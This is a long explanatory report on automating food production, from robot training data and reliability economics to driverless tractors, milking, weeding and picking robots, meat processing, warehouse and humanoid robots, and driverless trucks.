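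Goldberg attributes slow progress in robotics to a lack of data. By a common estimate, one person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large model of language and images. Training a robot requires video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest such dataset Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year's worth. He calculates that collecting a robot dataset on the scale of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years at that rate. He accepts that general-purpose robots will eventually arrive, but thinks investors may not wait long enough.

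Simulation could produce robot data much faster than real time. Goldberg says it works well for flying and walking but is unreliable for handling, where tiny errors in simulating friction and contact can determine the outcome. A robot can learn a grasp that works perfectly in the simulator and then drop the real object. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to build simulated environments and training data, which would make simulations more varied. More variety won't correct the errors in friction, though, unless AI also helps make the underlying physics more accurate.

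Video is even more plentiful. Goldberg puts the amount on YouTube at about 35,000 years, including a great deal of cooking. He objects that flat video doesn't show exactly how the fingers moved in three dimensions or record force. Physical Intelligence has since reported that its models begin to transfer skills from videos of people to robots as the models grow. If that continues, a robot might learn the order of steps in filleting a fish from video, but it would still need practice to learn how hard to press the knife.

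Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do useful work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, combined learned models with conventional engineering to build machines that sort parcels. In four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and gathered 22 years of robot data. The same approach with 100,000 robots running around the clock would produce 100,000 years of data in one year. Most of that data would be repetitive, however, and a million hours of sorting parcels would teach a robot little about handling raw chicken. Feedback on food handling is also slow. A camera shows immediately that a robot has dropped a peach, but a bruise may not appear for days.

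The 100,000-year figure also depends on robots needing as much movement data as language models need text. Astra's results are evidence against this, because it had no extra training for the tests and still outperformed models trained on robot demonstrations. However, OpenAI may have included robot data earlier in its training. Playground suspects that AI companies are now tuning their models for robots, because the newest models control robots better than their coding ability would predict. Even so, knowledge from text and images seems to replace some of the missing demonstrations, mainly in working out what to do. Goldberg's argument still looks strong for contact and precise movement, where Astra is weakest.

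### How reliable a robot needs to be

A robot that usually succeeds can still be useless to a business if someone has to stand beside it. Suppose a packing robot handles 1,000 items an hour and an attendant takes two minutes to clear each failure. The number of robots one attendant can look after is 60 minutes divided by the minutes of help each robot needs per hour:

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Minutes of help per hour | Robots per attendant |
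|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 80 | 160 | 0.4 |
| 97% | 30 | 60 | 1 |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2 | 30 |

At a 92 per cent success rate, each robot would need more than two attendants. Even the small increase from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts spending on attendants' wages per item by nine-tenths.

Slower robots don't much change the number of items one attendant can support. At a 99 per cent success rate, an attendant who can clear 30 failures an hour can support 3,000 items an hour, whether they are handled by three fast robots or by about 18 robots working at the 165 items an hour that Physical Intelligence's machine achieved. The 92 per cent figure for the company's laundry robot is the share of time it ran without help, not its success rate per item. If each robot kept a person busy for the other 8 per cent, one person could in principle cover about 12 robots.

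Figures from Ambi's machines allow a rough check of the arithmetic. The machines have sorted 100 million parcels in 22 years of operation, or about 520 an hour, and Goldberg says they drop a parcel a few times an hour. At three drops an hour, the success rate would be about 99.4 per cent, and every ten machines would need one attendant.

Actual staffing would be less efficient, since several robots may fail at once and some failures take longer than two minutes to clear. Failures involving food can also be more disruptive. A dropped parcel can go back on the belt, but a broken jar of sauce can stop a line while staff clean it and throw away everything nearby. Outdoors, the attendant may also have to walk across a muddy field to reach the robot.

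### Better control or better hands

AGI might solve many of these problems by itself. Binder expects that it could run robots because the remote jobs it could do, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and the ability to keep learning. People with those skills can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine, so an AI with them should be able to as well.

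Binder's main evidence that existing machines are good enough comes from teleoperation. People began using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. If a person can do a job through a machine, the machine's body is adequate for that job, and robots lack only the controller. Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses. These have two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch, and are less capable than today's robot hands.

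Brooks thinks makers of humanoid robots share this kind of optimism and underestimate the importance of touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Yet Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure announced in 2025 that they would train their robots on video of people at work, which contains no touch data.

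Brooks adds that the great successes of machine learning depended on recording the right signals. Engineers had spent decades working out which parts of speech and images people need, but nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. In September 2025 he predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money, though this does not affect the experiment.

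The match experiment partly supports Binder's view that intelligence can make up for poor sensing, because the woman lit the match without feeling in her fingertips. But she took four times as long, and that delay would matter in a factory. Split hooks also provide some feeling, because the cable lets the user sense through the shoulder how hard the hook is pulling.

Since 2025, robots with cameras and simple grippers have done more than Brooks expected. He had cited 15 challenges set by Holson, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, as examples of what robots could not do. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots completed most of them after extra training for the tasks. Holson has since set harder ones, which no robot has yet completed. Developers are also adding touch sensing. 机器之心's *CoRL 2026重磅开源！Sharpa世界联觉模型实现真实扰动鲁棒手内操作* (2026) describes a model that uses sparse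 touch readings to help a robot hand keep hold of an object when something pushes the hand.

The two men disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In replies to readers, Brooks says he is arguing only that ordinary cameras will not be enough, and that he does not object to other sensors. He accepts that people without arms can live full lives, but says they could not do factory jobs unless someone reorganised the work. Binder wants to reorganise it by mounting tools directly on robot arms and designing equipment so that machines can easily reach and replace parts. Brooks expects plenty of robots within 15 years, many with wheels and simple grippers, though he thinks people will still call them humanoids.

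Binder concedes that no robot hand matches a human one. He guesses that if industry had to automate everything today, it would fail at a few per cent of tasks. These include threading limp cables, working by feel where no camera can see, and repairing old machinery in cramped spaces. He expects people to do these tasks until better sensors and new designs reduce their number.

That guess covers heavy industry, and the remainder is probably larger in food. An engineer can replace a floppy cable with a rigid connector, but chicken skin, lettuce and dough are naturally limp. Cooks and growers also judge ripeness and doneness partly by touch. Repairs are difficult for robots too. When wet straw jams a harvester, someone has to reach behind the guards, feel for the blockage and pull it out, often in mud and poor light.

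## Automation on farms, from driverless tractors to fruit picking

Farm work is most automated where it requires the least dexterity. On grain farms, machines already do nearly all the handling, so a computer only has to replace the driver. Milking requires precise contact with the animal, but it takes place in a barn, where conditions are easier to control. Weeding robots must find small plants outdoors, but they don't have to handle the weeds gently. Picking soft fruit requires finding hidden fruit outdoors and handling it gently, and people still do most of it.

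### Driverless tractors in grain fields

A tractor pulls the plough, planter or sprayer, and a combine harvester cuts and threshes the grain. Many of these machines already steer themselves by satellite while a driver watches from the cab. To work without a driver, the machine must also detect people and obstacles, and alert someone when a planter jams or runs out of seed.

Manufacturers began with tillage, the loosening of soil before planting. Mistakes in tillage are easy to fix because a tractor can go back over a strip it has missed, whereas planting seed at the wrong depth may reduce the whole season's crop. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), a Deere manager explains that the farmer drives into a field he has already mapped, adjusts the tool, gets out and leaves the tractor to work. Sixteen cameras on the cab roof give a view all round the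 tractor and the tool behind it, according to the Illinois Soybean Association.

Farmers can make some existing tractors driverless with a retrofit kit. After five years of work with test customers, John Deere (2025) released a kit that fits some of its large tractors built since 2020. The tools that the tractors pull need even less alteration. *Deere Introduces See & Spray Gen 2* (DTN/Progressive Farmer, 2026) reports that preparing a ripper, which breaks up deep soil, mainly means adding a mast for a satellite receiver and some wiring. Deere's rival AGCO has developed its own retrofit kit for tillage, which *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes as a digital driver for simple field tasks.

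The best-documented case of driverless planting is a farm in New Haven, Kentucky. Its owner, Quint Pottinger, sold two large tractors and two 16-row planters and replaced them with one 135-horsepower tractor, an 8-row planter and a $70,000 kit from Sabanto, an Iowa company. The kit consists of antennas, a satellite receiver, cameras and infrared sensors that detect obstacles. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the tractor planted all 2,000 acres (about 810 hectares) of his row crops in spring 2026. Strip-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel* claims more narrowly that he was the first in Kentucky and joined fewer than 50 such farms nationwide. The detailed results cover only his maize, about 850 acres.

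Pottinger started the tractor at about six in the morning and it ran until around midnight. He explained in KET's *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency* that when it finished a field, it sent him pictures from its four cameras and waited for his permission to cross into the next one. It needed permission again to start planting. Before the season, Miller (2026) reported in *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* that Pottinger and his two employees would still inspect the planter several times a day, refill it with seed and refuel the tractor. Driverless tractors may not use public roads, so he gave up some land and kept farms that the tractor could reach across fields. At harvest, a driver still operates the combine.

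The tractor planted 840 acres of maize in ten and a half days, or 80 acres a day. At that pace, 2,000 acres would take 25 days. Pottinger had hoped for 19 days, and his two large planters used to take 23. The one small machine nearly matched the two large ones by working longer hours, but it probably didn't get the whole crop planted sooner. He chose to run the tractor slowly because this places the seed at a more even depth.

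Pottinger estimates that planting now costs $828 an hour instead of $2,800. The hourly figures exaggerate the saving because the small planter covers less ground in an hour. At the 7 acres an hour he assumed, the new cost is about $118 an acre. The old machines worked six to eight hours a day for 23 days, which puts their cost at $190 to $260 an acre. The cost per acre therefore fell by roughly 40 to 55 per cent.

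Most of that saving comes from the new equipment, which cost about $200,000, compared with $750,000 for the old. Farmers bought ever larger tractors partly because each one needed a driver, and a small tractor becomes more attractive when it can work 16 hours a day by itself. Sabanto's chief executive, Craig Rupp, expects farms to use swarms of small machines for this reason, though he has a financial interest in that outcome because his company sells kits.

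Driverless tractors are still very rare. In spring 2026 Sabanto supported 200 to 300 driverless tractor kits across the United States, Canada and Australia, many of them for mowing, tillage and seeding, while the United States alone has about 1.9 million farms. The range of tasks is widening. In November, High Plains Journal's *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had added support for a widely sold planter control system. Driverless orchard tractors are less advanced. *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program* (Martin, 2026) reported in October that Kubota and the software company Agtonomy were still piloting a model for spraying, mowing and cultivation.

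### Milking robots

Milking is one of the few harvests that a machine can carry out from beginning to end, as McFadden and Raff (2026), in *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States*, point out. In the most common design, a "box" robot, the cow does part of the work by walking in:

1. A sensor in the cow's collar identifies her, and the stall opens if she is due for milking. A portion of feed encourages her to enter.
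2. The robot washes her teats, which removes manure and stimulates the flow of milk.
3. Lasers, ultrasound or another detection system locate the teats in three dimensions, and an arm attaches four cups one after another.
4. Sensors measure the quantity and quality of milk from each quarter of the udder.
5. The cups come off, the robot disinfects the teats and a gate directs the cow to the right part of the barn.

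A milking robot has to find the cow's teats, which are small and move, but the stall holds the cow in roughly the same position each time, the barn keeps out rain and low sun, and the robot keeps a record of each animal. The farmer still has to fetch cows that won't come in, treat sick ones and deal with breakdowns.

Box milking robots first appeared in the Netherlands in 1992. By 2017 farms around the world had more than 35,000 of them, mostly in Europe. In the United States, farms that use robots produced 6 per cent of the milk in 2021, up from 4 per cent in 2016. DairyNews.today's *How Dairy Robots Are Changing Work for Cows and Farmers* credits Lely, a Dutch manufacturer, with about 135,000 robots worldwide, but that total includes machines for other jobs, such as feeding and cleaning.

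American adoption of milking robots depends on herd size. In 2021, 13 per cent of farms with 150 to 499 cows used them, compared with 3 per cent of farms with more than 500 and almost none with fewer than 50. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies* suggests that a robot saves the smallest farms little cash because they rely on unpaid family labour, while the largest already spread their labour costs over a lot of milk and would have to rebuild their milking parlours to fit robots. These survey estimates are imprecise, so the change since 2016 is less certain than the pattern by size.

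A different robotic system, designed for very large herds, uses robotic arms to clean the teats and attach the cups while cows stand on a slowly turning platform. One person can run it, whereas an ordinary rotating parlour usually needs four to six. But industry experts told McFadden and Raff that fewer than ten American dairies were using one in 2024. Large dairies hire mostly immigrant workers, so the case for buying one depends heavily on wages and immigration policy.

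### Weeding machines

A weeding robot has to tell weeds from crops, but it doesn't have to hold either. If it misses one weed in twenty, the farmer may hardly notice, and if it occasionally kills a lettuce, the neighbouring plants can fill some of the gap. This tolerance for error makes weeding a much better early use of computer vision than picking.

Deere's See & Spray is the system with the largest reported area. Cameras along a sprayer's boom scan the ground as the machine drives over it, a computer identifies the weeds, and individual nozzles open above them. This automates the decision about where to spray, but a person can still drive the machine. AgWeb's *Faster Tillage, Smarter Spraying* reports, using figures from Deere, that the system covered more than 5 million US acres in the previous year and cut the use of non-residual herbicide, the kind that kills weeds already growing,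 by nearly half. That area equals less than 3 per cent of the about 180 million acres of maize and soybeans that American farmers plant. Deere is extending the system to wheat, barley and other crops for 2027.

Dirt is still a problem for automated farm machines. On its second-generation sprayer, Deere moved cameras that had been behind the tyres, because dust interfered with them there.

Vegetable growers, who often pay people to weed by hand, have more to gain from machines that treat single plants. Some of these machines burn weeds with lasers. Verdant Robotics' SharpShooter aims a small dose of chemicals at each plant. Evertiq's *Sabanto, Verdant Robotics integrate autonomous tractor operation* (2026) reports that since July 2026 it has been able to work behind a tractor fitted with Sabanto's self-driving kit. This combination needs no weeding crew or driver, although someone still has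 to supply chemicals and fuel. Organic farmers, who can't use most herbicides, may benefit even more. At a demonstration by the University of Vermont (2026), three small robots divided a field between them without covering the same ground twice. A state official who watched thought they could transform organic farming once the price came down.

Robotic weeding products are changing quickly enough that *Robotic Weeding* (Anderson, 2026), a handout for crop advisers, warns readers to check that its information is still correct before using it.

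### Picking fruit and vegetables

A picking robot moves along a row, looks for ripe fruit, and extends an arm that removes the fruit by gripping, cutting or suction. It then has to put the fruit down without bruising it. People set the machine up, change full trays and pick whatever it leaves behind.

Published field trials show how much a picking robot's results depend on the plant. In 2017 Silwal, Davidson and colleagues reported a test in a Washington orchard where the apple trees had been trained to grow in a flat plane. Their robot picked 127 of the 150 apples it attempted, or 84 per cent, at an average of 6.0 seconds each. A person who fills a 400-kilogram bin with 200-gram apples in an hour picks 2,000, or one every 1.8 seconds, and gets nearly all of the fruit.

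Strawberries grow in clusters, which makes them harder to pick. A robot built by Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2019) picked 97 per cent of strawberries that hung by themselves. In continuous picking on a farm, it picked 59 per cent but damaged about one in eleven of those, so it picked only 54 per cent without damage. Each berry took 7.5 seconds, or 10.6 including the robot's other movements. A person who fills eight 4-kilogram trays an hour with 25-gram berries takes 2.8 seconds per berry, and usually sorts and packs them at the same time.

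In a greenhouse trial by Arad, Balendonck and colleagues (2020), a robot harvested only 18 per cent of sweet peppers with the crop as growers normally keep it. Success rose to 61 per cent after the team cleared away leaves and neighbouring fruit that blocked the robot's path. Each pepper took 24 seconds, and the robot spent about half of that time putting the fruit down and moving to the next place.

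All three trials are older than the robot models of 2026, which are far better at interpreting a scene. A newer model might find more of the hidden strawberries and choose better paths to them. But GPT-6.2 Astra took an average of 10.1 seconds to choose one set of movements, longer than the strawberry robot took to pick a berry, so a grower would need a faster model to control the arm. Putting several arms on one machine would also make it faster, but more expensive.

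Growers can make fruit easier for robots to pick by changing how they grow it. Strawberries grown on raised tables hang clear of the leaves, and apple trees trained flat expose more fruit. Arad's results suggest that these changes may help as much as better software, though a grower can alter a greenhouse crop much sooner than an orchard.

### The cost of a short season

Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours, which takes six weeks if it works day and night. A harvest robot, which might work 600 hours a year, would need 1.7 years.

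Real machines cost more, so the table repeats the calculation for Sabanto's kit, using the 304 hours in Pottinger's planting plan, and for a fruit picker that costs as much as a milking robot. McFadden and Raff estimate that a milking robot costs $150,000 to $200,000, plus $20,000 to $25,000 a year for maintenance. The assumed saving in each row is $30, one worker's hourly cost, for every hour the machine runs. The table leaves out maintenance and interest.

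| Machine | Price | Hours a year | Years to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's robot, working non-stop | $30,000 | 8,760 | 0.1 |
| Binder's robot, harvest only | $30,000 | 600 | 1.7 |
| Driverless tractor kit, planting only | $70,000 | 304 | 7.7 |
| Picker at the price of a milking robot | $150,000 | 600 | 8.3 |

The last row looks much worse once maintenance is included. The picker would save $18,000 in wages each year, but a milking robot costs at least $20,000 a year to maintain. If the picker were as expensive to maintain, it would never pay for itself. A picker that worked only a few weeks a year would presumably wear out more slowly, but it would also work in mud and dust.

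Milking robots can earn back such a price because they work every day. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Robotic milking affects labor costs differently depending on farm size* reports that on farms with 50 to 149 cows, unpaid labour cost $5.30 per hundred pounds of milk with robots and $9.22 without. If one robot milks 60 cows that each give 24,000 pounds of milk a year, the difference comes to about $56,000 a year. After maintenance, the robot would pay for itself in roughly four to six and a half years.

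This saving is the family's own time, which has value but doesn't repay a bank loan. Among farms with 150 to 499 cows, those with robots spent $0.93 less on paid workers per hundred pounds of milk, or about $13,000 a year per robot, which wouldn't cover maintenance. These farms are the most likely to use robots, so they must expect other benefits, such as more milk per cow or fewer hours in the parlour for the owner. McFadden and Raff estimate that robots raise a dairy's net returns by 13 per cent after allowing for differences between farms. Their measure includes overheads as well as running costs, so it is better evidence of profit than the wage bill.

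In fruit picking, a robot's speed matters as much as its price. A robot that takes 6 seconds to pick an apple does 30 per cent as much work as a person who takes 1.8. At that rate it saves $9 an hour, so Binder's $30,000 robot would need 3,333 hours, or five and a half harvests, to pay for itself. If it could also pick at night, doubling its hours, it would need just under three harvests.

A contractor could use robots for more of the year by moving them between regions as crops ripen, as American crews already do with combines. A more versatile robot could prune in winter, weed in spring and pack fruit after the harvest. Both approaches would bring robots closer to Binder's round-the-clock case, and the second is a strong argument for general-purpose robots over specialised pickers.

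Counting only saved wages can also leave out the main benefit, as it does on Pottinger's farm. Savings on planting wages would take nearly eight years to cover the price of the kit, but the kit also allowed him to replace $750,000 of equipment with $200,000 of equipment in a single year. Fruit growers who pick by hand have no expensive machine to sell, so they can't save money this way.

### What holds farmers back

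Farmers raise price and doubts about the return in almost every survey, whoever runs it. CNH, which makes tractors and combines, surveyed 217 farmers in the United States and Canada, and Kervin (2026), in *Farmers are buying precision tech but cost still stalls deals*, reports that precision technology is now mainstream but cost still holds up purchases. "Precision technology" covers much more than driverless machines, so the survey doesn't measure demand for robots specifically. The AG Information Network of the West's *Ag Trade Mission to Vietnam and Farmers Warming Up to Autonomy* (2026) describes farmers as increasingly open to autonomous equipment, though high costs and uncertain returns keep adoption low.

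Hexagon, which sells positioning equipment for driverless tractors, published a study in December 2026 with contributions from several machinery manufacturers. According to FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026), the main obstacles identified in the study are affordability, reliability, skills and poor mobile coverage. The contributors expect the first machines to be hybrids that a farmer would drive to the field and then leave to work. These companies have a reason to be optimistic about adoption, so it is fairly convincing when they admit that price is a serious problem.

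Research from outside the industry also finds that cost discourages adoption. An academic survey of dairies in California and Wisconsin, summarised in Choices, found that labour shortages encourage farmers to buy milking robots, but the upfront cost and uncertain long-term benefits deter them. In RFD-TV's *Not many dairy farms are using automated milking systems, why?*, the Wisconsin researcher Jalyssa Beaudry reports that 75 per cent of the farmers she interviewed didn't use the robots, mainly because of the cost of buying and maintaining them. Her interviewees were probably not typical, since the remaining quarter is far above the 3 or 4 per cent of all American dairies that used the robots in 2021.

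Connectivity can be another cost. Sabanto's system normally relies on mobile signals, and Pottinger uses the satellite service Starlink as a backup and to watch the planter remotely. Farms without good coverage need machines that can process camera images on board and either keep working safely or stop when the connection fails.

A breakdown during a short harvest can cost a farmer more than the repair, because the fruit keeps ripening while the machine is out of use. Many modern machines need the manufacturer's software to diagnose faults. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere, accusing it of forcing farmers to use authorised dealers for repairs. Driverless machines contain more sensors and software than ordinary ones, so access to repair tools will matter even more to the farmers who buy them.

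### Safety rules

A driverless tractor must detect a child or a dog in its path and stop, and regulators have to decide when to trust it to do so. California, which grows much of America's fruit and vegetables, wrote a rule in the 1970s that required an operator at the controls of any self-propelled farm machine in motion, with limited exceptions. A driverless tractor saves no wages if it must still carry an operator. Monarch Tractor, which makes electric tractors, asked the state to change the rule, but the state's workplace-safety standards board refused in 2022.

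The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, allows autonomous mobile machines but requires that a human supervisor be able to receive information from them remotely and stop them. This suits a farmer who watches several tractors from an office, as long as the connection works. Manufacturers must also show that the machine can operate safely around people, which is easier in a fenced barn or an empty grain field than in an orchard full of pickers.

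### Sales, funding and failures

The International Federation of Robotics counted close to 19,500 agricultural robots sold in 2024, a fall of 6 per cent. Its *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* attributes the fall mainly to cultivation and milking robots. The figures come from a sample of suppliers, so the true total is probably higher. Sales of all professional service robots rose by 24 per cent in 2025 to almost 250,000, according to the federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The three leading uses were transport, hospitality and cleaning. The federation warns against comparing its reports from different years.

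More companies are entering the market for crop robots than leaving it. Daily (2026), in *Is the crop robotics market maturing?*, reports on a survey by the consultancy The Mixing Bowl that lists 400 companies, 25 per cent more than in 2024. About a fifth of the companies on the 2024 list, around 64, had left the market, while 144 companies were new. Venture capital was becoming harder to find. Michael Rose, who contributed to the survey, described navigation for row crops as fully commercial, and the survey also found growth in spraying.

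Some developers have sold their technology to companies that grow or process food. Precision Farming Dealer describes a food company that bought weeding-robot technology for its own use. In 2025 the strawberry grower Oishii bought the assets of Tortuga AgTech, whose robots harvested strawberries. A grower that owns its robots can design the plants and the machine together, and doesn't need to persuade other farmers to buy the robots. The technology may then spread more slowly to those farmers.

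Some companies had no such buyer. In November 2025 Monarch warned employees that it might have to shut down. Western Growers' *2025* (2026), a review by an association of produce growers, welcomed the year's progress in navigation and laser weeding but concluded that whether growers buy depends mainly on a convincing return on investment. When a manufacturer fails, farmers who own its machines may lose access to spare parts and software updates years before the equipment wears out.

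## Automation in food processing, warehouses, trucks and shops

A litre of milk can travel from the cow to a supermarket's warehouse almost without anyone touching it. A robot milks the cow, a pump moves the milk into a tanker, and machines at the dairy heat the milk, pour it into identical bottles, and cap and label them. In beef plants, people with knives do most of the cutting. Both kinds of factory have level floors and good lighting, but beef is harder to automate because no two carcasses are the same.

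### Milling, bottling and meat cutting

Machines began handling powders and liquids long before computers. In the 1780s the American inventor Oliver Evans built a flour mill in which bucket elevators, screws and belts carried grain through every step with hardly any lifting by hand. This worked because grain pours, and one handful is much like the next. On a modern bottling line, uniform bottles likewise arrive at a known place and time, so a machine can repeat one fixed movement tens of thousands of times an hour. People change the settings between products, clear jams, and clean and repair the equipment.

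Carcasses vary in size, fat and proportions, so a meat cutter has to find the joints and bones in each one. Skilled cutters do this partly by touch, following the bone with the tip of the knife. A machine has to measure the carcass first. The New Zealand company Scott Technology makes systems that X-ray each lamb carcass and then cut between particular ribs. Danish pork plants use robots to open carcasses and split them in half. These are long, fairly straight cuts, and people still do most of the fine work of taking meat off the bone.

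How much of meat processing is automated depends largely on how alike the animals are. Poultry companies breed chickens to grow at the same rate and slaughter them at the same age, so machines on many American lines can pluck and gut up to 140 birds a minute. Pigs vary more than chickens, and cattle vary most.

A small loss of accuracy can also cancel the saving in wages. Suppose a beef carcass yields 270 kilograms of meat worth $10 a kilogram, and a machine leaves 2 per cent more of it on the bone than a skilled cutter would. The plant loses $54 per animal, enough to pay a $30-an-hour worker for almost two hours.

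This reliance on skilled manual workers left the meat supply vulnerable in spring 2020, when COVID-19 spread through American meat plants. At the worst point, the country's pork plants were slaughtering about 40 per cent fewer pigs than normal. Farmers had plenty of animals and shoppers wanted the meat, but some farmers had to kill pigs they could not sell.

Factories that make sandwiches and ready meals also rely heavily on people, because recipes change often and the ingredients are soft or sticky. Robots have begun to do some of this work. Chef Robotics, an American company, supplies robot arms that scoop portions of food into trays on a conveyor. Scooping rice does not require much precision, since a few extra grains do no harm and a scale can catch larger errors.

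### Moving shelves before picking items

In an ordinary warehouse, a worker who collects items for orders spends roughly half the time walking. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, found a way to remove the walking without making a robot that could pick anything up:

1. Workers store goods on free-standing shelf units that all have the same base.
2. When an order arrives, a flat robot drives under the right unit and lifts it.
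3. The robot follows markers on the floor to a workstation at the edge of the storage area.
4. A person takes the item from the shelf, and the robot carries the unit away.

The robot never touches the goods, so the shelf can hold tins of soup or bags of crisps. People stay out of the storage area, and if a robot stops, the others can drive around it. If walking took half of each worker's time, removing it doubles the number of items that worker can pick. To raise that number much further, the company has to automate the picking.

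Amazon's fleet passed one million robots in 2025, and most of the well-documented ones move goods. According to The Robot Report, its Hercules robots can lift 567 kilograms of stock and its Titan robots twice that. Recent AI improvements have also helped the robots move goods. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes DeepFleet, a set of models trained on millions of hours of warehouse data to predict traffic among the robots. Amazon expects it to shorten their travel times by 10 per cent. In June 2026, Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* reported an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational instructions.

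Automating picking has gone less smoothly. In 2025 Amazon said that Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in its warehouses, which leaves many for people to pick. That October, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. By February 2026, only four months later, Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations, though it said it would reuse the underlying technology.

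The robots also create some work. Amazon's highly automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30 per cent more staff in maintenance, reliability and engineering, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. These jobs are a small part of the workforce, so total staffing could easily fall even as they increase.

Companies elsewhere also favour robots that move goods. The International Federation of Robotics counted 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold worldwide in 2025, 21 per cent more than the year before. These made up 47 per cent of all professional service robots sold, and companies use them mainly to carry materials. Customers in the United States now rent service robots more often than they buy them. Renting suits a warehouse operator that may lose its contract with a supermarket before a purchased robot has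 paid for itself.

Grocery warehouses are easier to automate than Amazon's because they mostly send shops whole cardboard cases, which have flat sides and known weights, instead of single items. Symbotic, an American company, builds systems in which robots store cases and stack them on pallets in the order that suits the shop's aisles. In 2022 Walmart agreed to install these systems in all 42 of its regional distribution centres. Robots have more difficulty with chilled rooms, loose produce and torn packaging, and people still do much of that work.

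### Humanoid robots in warehouses

A humanoid robot could, in principle, use shelves, carts and workstations designed for people, so a warehouse would not need rebuilding. Companies have announced orders for thousands of these robots, but very few are working in warehouses.

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic crates called totes. The company had to publish its figures when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. According to those figures, as reported in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), Agility had commitments for nine customer sites in October but only three robots at the best-known one, a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. The company earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots in that period.

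At the Georgia site, Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes since 2024. If the total is close to that, the site averaged no more than about 150 totes a day. A person moving one every 30 seconds would move 150 in 75 minutes. Agility reports about 98 per cent accuracy while the robots are on task, but neither company has published how many totes each robot moves per hour or how often someone has to help.

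Agility's largest order is for 1,000 robots of a new model, of which it has built about ten. The customer is a related party, and the contract depends on the robots meeting agreed milestones. The order is still a useful guide to price. It is worth about $300 million over three years, or $100,000 per robot per year. To match the cost of a person who works at the same speed for $30 an hour, a robot would have to work 3,333 hours a year. A warehouse with two full shifts could provide those hours. In a packing house that ran for 600 hours during the harvest, the same robot would cost $167 an hour.

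GXO also has an agreement with the Texan company Apptronik and plans to use up to 1,000 of its Apollo humanoids over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the number depends on trials that begin in 2027. The first deployment would follow late that year. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. His assessment is more informative than the size of the orders, because GXO is renting from several competing manufacturers and has little reason to play down the technology.

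### Driverless trucks

A truck on a motorway doesn't have to grasp anything, and its route may be the same every day, so investors expected long-distance trucking to become driverless early. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) recounts how many of the companies they backed failed, and how Uber and Waymo both abandoned their truck projects. Paxton, a roboticist, attributes much of the difficulty to the consequences of a mistake. A loaded truck at 65 miles an hour needs roughly 160 metres to stop, compared with less than 100 for a car, so it must detect obstacles much earlier. A broken-down truck can also block several lanes. US rules require warning devices on the road behind it, and a driverless truck has nobody on board to put them there.

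Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, is the leading American company in driverless long-distance freight. It began commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, then added a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso (FreightWaves, *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*). In October 2025 it had five trucks in operation (Transport Topics, *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*, 2025). Its total driverless mileage passed 250,000 in January 2026 and reached 440,000 by June, on ten routes across the southern states.

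Aurora kept an observer in the cab for some of those miles because a partner had asked for one. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says that its second generation of trucks would remove the need for an observer. Those trucks began running in July without anyone behind the wheel. Aurora (2026) expected the new trucks' self-driving equipment to cost half as much as the previous version, and planned to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of the year. Even 200 would be a tiny fraction of the millions of heavy trucks on American roads.

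Aurora reports no collisions for which its system was responsible in 440,000 miles. That is encouraging, but one long-distance truck covers about that distance in four or five years. Large trucks in the United States have roughly one fatal crash for every 60 million miles they drive. Aurora would need about 180 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its trucks do no worse. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would take four and a half years to cover that distance. Evidence from less serious crashes would accumulate sooner.

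Food companies are among the early customers for driverless trucks. Aurora's partners include McLane, which supplies convenience shops and restaurants, and Hirschbach, a refrigerated haulier that has agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system. American drivers must stop after 11 hours at the wheel (Fung, 2026, *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*) and rest for ten hours. At 60 miles an hour, a 1,000-mile journey takes one driver about 27 hours including the rest. A driverless truck could finish it in 17, so perishable food such as lettuce would reach the shop with ten more hours of shelf life.

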